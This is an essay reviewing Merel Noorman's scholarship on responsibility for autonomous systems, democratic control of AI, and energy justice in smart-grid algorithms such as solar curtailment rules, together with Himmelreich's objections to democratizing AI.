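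A collaborative robot can make it easy to blame an operator who had little chance to decide well. If she has to decide whether to approve an attack with only ten seconds and a blurred image, there will still be a record that a human made the decision.

In *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022), a teacher of military ethics describes a related unfairness. Young officers learn that they are responsible for preventing war crimes, but the defence consultants who help determine what equipment those officers will have use computer simulations that leave out civilians. A new lieutenant in her first battle is held fully accountable. The consultants have more power and more time to think than she does, but their contribution is too indirect for anyone to hold them personally responsible.

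Johnson and Noorman can reply that this is why people should examine responsibility practices. In discussing the hospital robot, they consider designers, buyers and managers as well as operators. They also say that institutions, law and policy have to create the conditions in which people can be responsible. Nissenbaum's distinction between liability and accountability supports this reply. Once a court has found someone liable, others may be excused, but accountability applies to everyone who contributed to the outcome.

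This reply is convincing as a guide to designing better practices, but it is less clear how those practices would come about. Noorman describes responsibility as the outcome of negotiations, but the parties rarely have equal power. A manufacturer can hire lawyers to write its contracts, and a general can rewrite procedures. A drone operator usually has to accept terms that others set, and the people under the drone have no say.

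## Democratic control of AI

Noorman's later work is about how people can get a say in the AI systems that affect them. She began this work at Tilburg, focusing mainly on electricity networks, and continued it in Amsterdam. Her central question, according to her profile page at Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, is how society can keep control over new technology and how to ensure democratic oversight as systems become more complex.

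### Access and influence

"Democratization of AI" can mean giving people wider access to AI or giving them more say over how it is built and used. A city that offers every resident a free chatbot widens access, but residents have a say only if they can influence decisions such as whether the city uses a chatbot to handle benefit claims.

When technology companies talk about democratizing AI, they often mean making it accessible. Noorman and Swierstra (2023) begin *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* with a Google engineer, Cassie Kozyrkov, who compared democratizing AI to building an affordable microwave that anyone can use. Another paper, *Democratising AI* (2023), distinguishes between democratizing AI's use, development, profits and governance. It gives governance precedence because people might democratically decide to limit access. "Broad accessibility" is a better term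 when the only aim is to make AI available to everyone.

Noorman's Amsterdam profile mentions making AI accessible to citizens, companies and public organisations, and building transparency, explainability and societal values into its design and use. A company could do all of this without giving people a say. Noorman is clearer in her article with Tsjalling Swierstra, of Maastricht University's philosophy department, where they think everyone affected by such technologies should have a say over the values built into them.

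### The argument with Swierstra

Noorman and Swierstra start from decisions that bind everyone. People can't opt out of an electricity grid or a traffic control system as easily as they can delete a photo app. When AI helps run these systems, its designers' choices are political because they affect who gets what.

One example is whether to give smart electricity meters a remote-controlled switch. The switch would make it easier for companies to offer services such as prepaid electricity, which may suit some households, but hackers could use it to cut off a whole neighbourhood.

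Most of their examples come from renewable energy communities, whose members produce, use and trade energy together. Software may schedule when members' electric cars charge, and whoever chooses the machine-learning model for this also decides how much freedom the drivers have. Some models schedule charging efficiently but leave drivers little choice of time, while others are less efficient but use prices to keep the timetable flexible.

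For their account of democracy, Noorman and Swierstra turn to the Canadian political theorist Mark Warren. He considers a political system democratic if it performs three functions:

- Empowered inclusion: the people affected by a decision have real power to influence it.
- Collective agenda and will formation: they turn their separate interests into shared priorities and judgments.
- Collective decision capacity: they can make binding decisions and carry them out.

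Warren lists seven practices that help with these tasks: recognising one another as members, resisting, deliberating, voting, representing, joining groups and exiting. Each has weaknesses. Deliberation lets people revise their views, but it takes time and can harden disagreements. Voting is quick and treats people as equals, but the result doesn't show why they voted as they did. So most democracies combine the two.

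Noorman and Swierstra use this framework to assess five proposals for democratizing AI, and find that each relies on only a few of the practices. Koster and colleagues, for instance, have an algorithm suggest ways of sharing resources and let people choose one by majority vote. Their method leaves out the discussion in which voters might change their minds. Buhmann and Fieseler favour citizen panels and similar bodies, which can deliberate but usually have little power to enforce their decisions.

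Some of this criticism is a little unfair, since a paper about voting does not have to describe a whole democracy. Noorman and Swierstra put a more damaging question to another of the five, Iyad Rahwan, when they ask how citizens would make profit-driven companies obey, but they don't really answer it themselves.

Their own addition is the sociotechnical perspective. Warren has little to say about technology, and they argue that it changes how each democratic practice works:

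- A household may legally belong to an energy community, but the software cannot take it into account if it lacks the equipment to supply data.
- When software trades energy between neighbours automatically, they may never discuss whether to aim for lower costs or lower emissions.
- Software can carry out a community's decision reliably, but members will struggle to object to a system they do not understand.

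This also means consulting people once, at the design stage, is not enough. Suppose the members agree that cars should charge in order of arrival, and some years later most of them want doctors to go first. They need software that allows the change and a way to decide on it. Noorman and Swierstra suggest tools that explain a system's decisions, and "contestability by design", which includes building in ways for people to request human review.

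The article offers an untested framework. The energy community that changes its mind is a made-up example, and Noorman and Swierstra left boxes in their overview of risks and opportunities empty for others to fill in.

### Solar power and fairness

Energy companies and researchers use AI to forecast supply and demand, schedule battery charging and control household appliances. Noorman, Espinosa Apráez and Lavrijssen examined these uses in their 2023 literature review, "AI and Energy Justice". In a 2023 lecture in Delft, *AI in smart electricity systems*, Noorman explained energy justice as a fair distribution of benefits and burdens, equitable access to decision-making, and adequate recognition of different groups.

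On a sunny day, solar panels may feed so much power into a local network that the voltage rises too high. The network operator can prevent this by temporarily reducing, or curtailing, the output of some panels. A crude method is to curtail the homes furthest from the transformer, where the voltage is highest. Those households may lose payments for their electricity and have to buy power from the grid, while neighbours closer to the transformer keep earning.

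Engineers can spread the losses more widely in several ways. The article discusses three rules from work by Gebbran and colleagues. Suppose one household could export 2 kilowatts and another 6, and the network has to cut the total by 2 kilowatts.

| Rule | Smaller exporter loses | Larger exporter loses |
|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts | 1 kW | 1 kW |
| Cuts in proportion to possible exports | 0.5 kW | 1.5 kW |
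| Highest exporters first | 0 kW | 2 kW |

An engineer could defend any of these rules as fair. Gebbran and colleagues, who did not use machine learning, made the choice of rule explicit. The machine-learning methods in the article mostly leave it implicit. One uses a neural network and cuts every household's output by the same percentage. Another rewards a program at each connection for losing as little power as possible, and may reproduce geographic inequalities in the historical data.

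All of these methods account only for the owners of solar panels. Sharing the cuts more fairly among owners could waste more solar power in total, and so raise electricity bills for households with no panels. The software also has no information on whether a connection belongs to a wealthy homeowner, a social housing block or a home for the elderly. More detailed data would help, but would mean some loss of privacy.

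In the methods reviewed, researchers and designers decide what counts as fair. Noorman and her co-authors want the people affected to have some representation in that decision and a way to object later. Objecting may be difficult, since a new measure of fairness could require engineers to retrain the system.

They found that the law gave only limited help. EU energy law includes rules on affordability and vulnerable consumers but doesn't name energy justice as a principle. The EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, treated AI in energy infrastructure as high-risk only when it served as a safety component, so a program that only decides whose solar power to curtail might not have qualified.

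The article shows that these design choices can have unfair results, not how often they do. It contains no new data on actual households.

### Himmelreich's objection

The political philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that broader participation is the right remedy. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, makes five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI:

- AI does not create the kind of demand for legitimacy that democracy answers.
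- Participation duplicates existing forms of governance.
- It uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices.
- It is morally short-sighted, so the public overlooks some problems and creates others.
- It is the wrong response to the injustices that worry its supporters.

He would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

In their article, Noorman and Swierstra answer the objection about legitimacy. As they explain it, Himmelreich thinks people can demand democratic justification from a system that coerces them, pervasively affects them or organises social cooperation. He argues that states do all three but AI on its own does none, so democratic institutions should make "coarse-grained" decisions, such as setting performance standards. He would leave "fine-grained" decisions, such as which data to use for training, to experts and companies, because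 making them democratically would take too many resources.

Noorman and Swierstra accept that a charging algorithm binds nobody without a grid, cars and residents, but they argue that it helps to shape the larger system that does bind people. They also doubt that anyone can neatly separate the two kinds of decision, because a public decision can change when engineers turn it into software. For example, elected politicians may call for electricity to be distributed fairly, and a private company may then treat this as a problem of optimising prices.

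The solar example supports them. The choice between equal and proportional cuts determines which household loses money, even though it looks like a technical detail. Himmelreich could respond that a regulator should choose the rule and let engineers apply it. That would deal with much of the problem if the regulator knows there is a choice to make, but the households that lose money may be the first to notice it.

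Noorman and Swierstra give no test for which technical choices need public debate. They need one, because a grid algorithm involves far too many choices to debate them all.

They do not reply to the objection about resources, but they could reply that they don't ask everyone to take part in everything. They criticise others for simply calling for more direct participation. Following Warren, they note that direct participation favours people with the most time, knowledge and confidence, which is close to Himmelreich's worry about injustice. Their framework also allows for representatives, so an energy community could elect a few members to review its charging rule once a year.

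More recent work mostly continues the argument. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which is about AI in public spaces, responds to the objections that participation costs too much and that citizens lack expertise. On cost, it argues that cities already pay for consultation on physical infrastructure and should compare the cost of participation with that of a harmful system. On expertise, it proposes that residents would have power over a system's objectives, limits and acceptable risks, and experts would work within them. This resembles Himmelreich's division between coarse and fine decisions, except that residents have more direct power over the coarse ones.

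In their position paper *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025), Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider mistaken, though they accept that democratization may have drawbacks.

The evidence needed depends on why people should have a say. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) distinguish the claim that democratic methods produce better outcomes from the claim that they prevent illegitimate authority or coercion. Noorman and Swierstra rely mainly on something like the second claim, since they start from decisions that people cannot escape. Their case therefore doesn't fail if residents choose no better than engineers. But a trial comparing the two groups' choices would help a city decide whether participation is worth its cost.

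### Generative AI and the work in Amsterdam

In the Tilburg University interview of 25 September 2023, Noorman's main complaint about generative AI was that ChatGPT "acts as if the answers generated are true". She mentioned an American lawyer who had failed to check the truth of his arguments. As examples of possible rules, she gave transparency requirements and a duty to disclose the use of AI, and she said that enforcers need to know enough about how the technology works. She also expected a kind of arms race with people who try to hack and abuse such systems.

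Noorman's advice to watch practice rather than speculate is in some tension with her remark in the same interview that now is the time to make choices. Her recommendations with Johnson also favour acting early. Her article with Swierstra suggests resolving this by making choices early, watching the results and keeping the system open to change. This approach works better for a local charging rule than for a chatbot that a foreign company controls.

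The research portal of Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences lists three talks by Noorman in September and October 2025, on generative AI as a researcher, research on AI governance, and the use and governance of AI in the energy transition. In December she took part in an event on a toolkit for responsible AI in public services. The portal gives only titles, so it does not show whether her views have changed since 2023.

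Two projects at the university address similar questions, although neither names Noorman among its researchers. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Public Relations & AI* describes a study of how Dutch municipalities can use generative AI without damaging their relationship with citizens. The Hague University of Applied Sciences leads the study, with Amsterdam's Responsible AI researchers as partners. They plan to record the experiences of local government staff first, then have researchers, civil servants and citizens develop a toolkit together. This fits Noorman's advice to look at what happens in practice. However, helping to write a toolkit does not necessarily give citizens the power to stop a municipality from using a chatbot.

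The other project, described on the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences page *Digital Autonomy that fits*, concerns news organisations that depend on a few mainly American technology companies. Researchers are working with the Dutch news outlets De Correspondent and Follow the Money to test open-source and European AI, including the language model GPT-NL, as a way of opening their archives to readers. They also plan design workshops with citizens and media professionals. In Warren's terms, a usable alternative would make exit possible, which would give newsrooms more influence over their suppliers.
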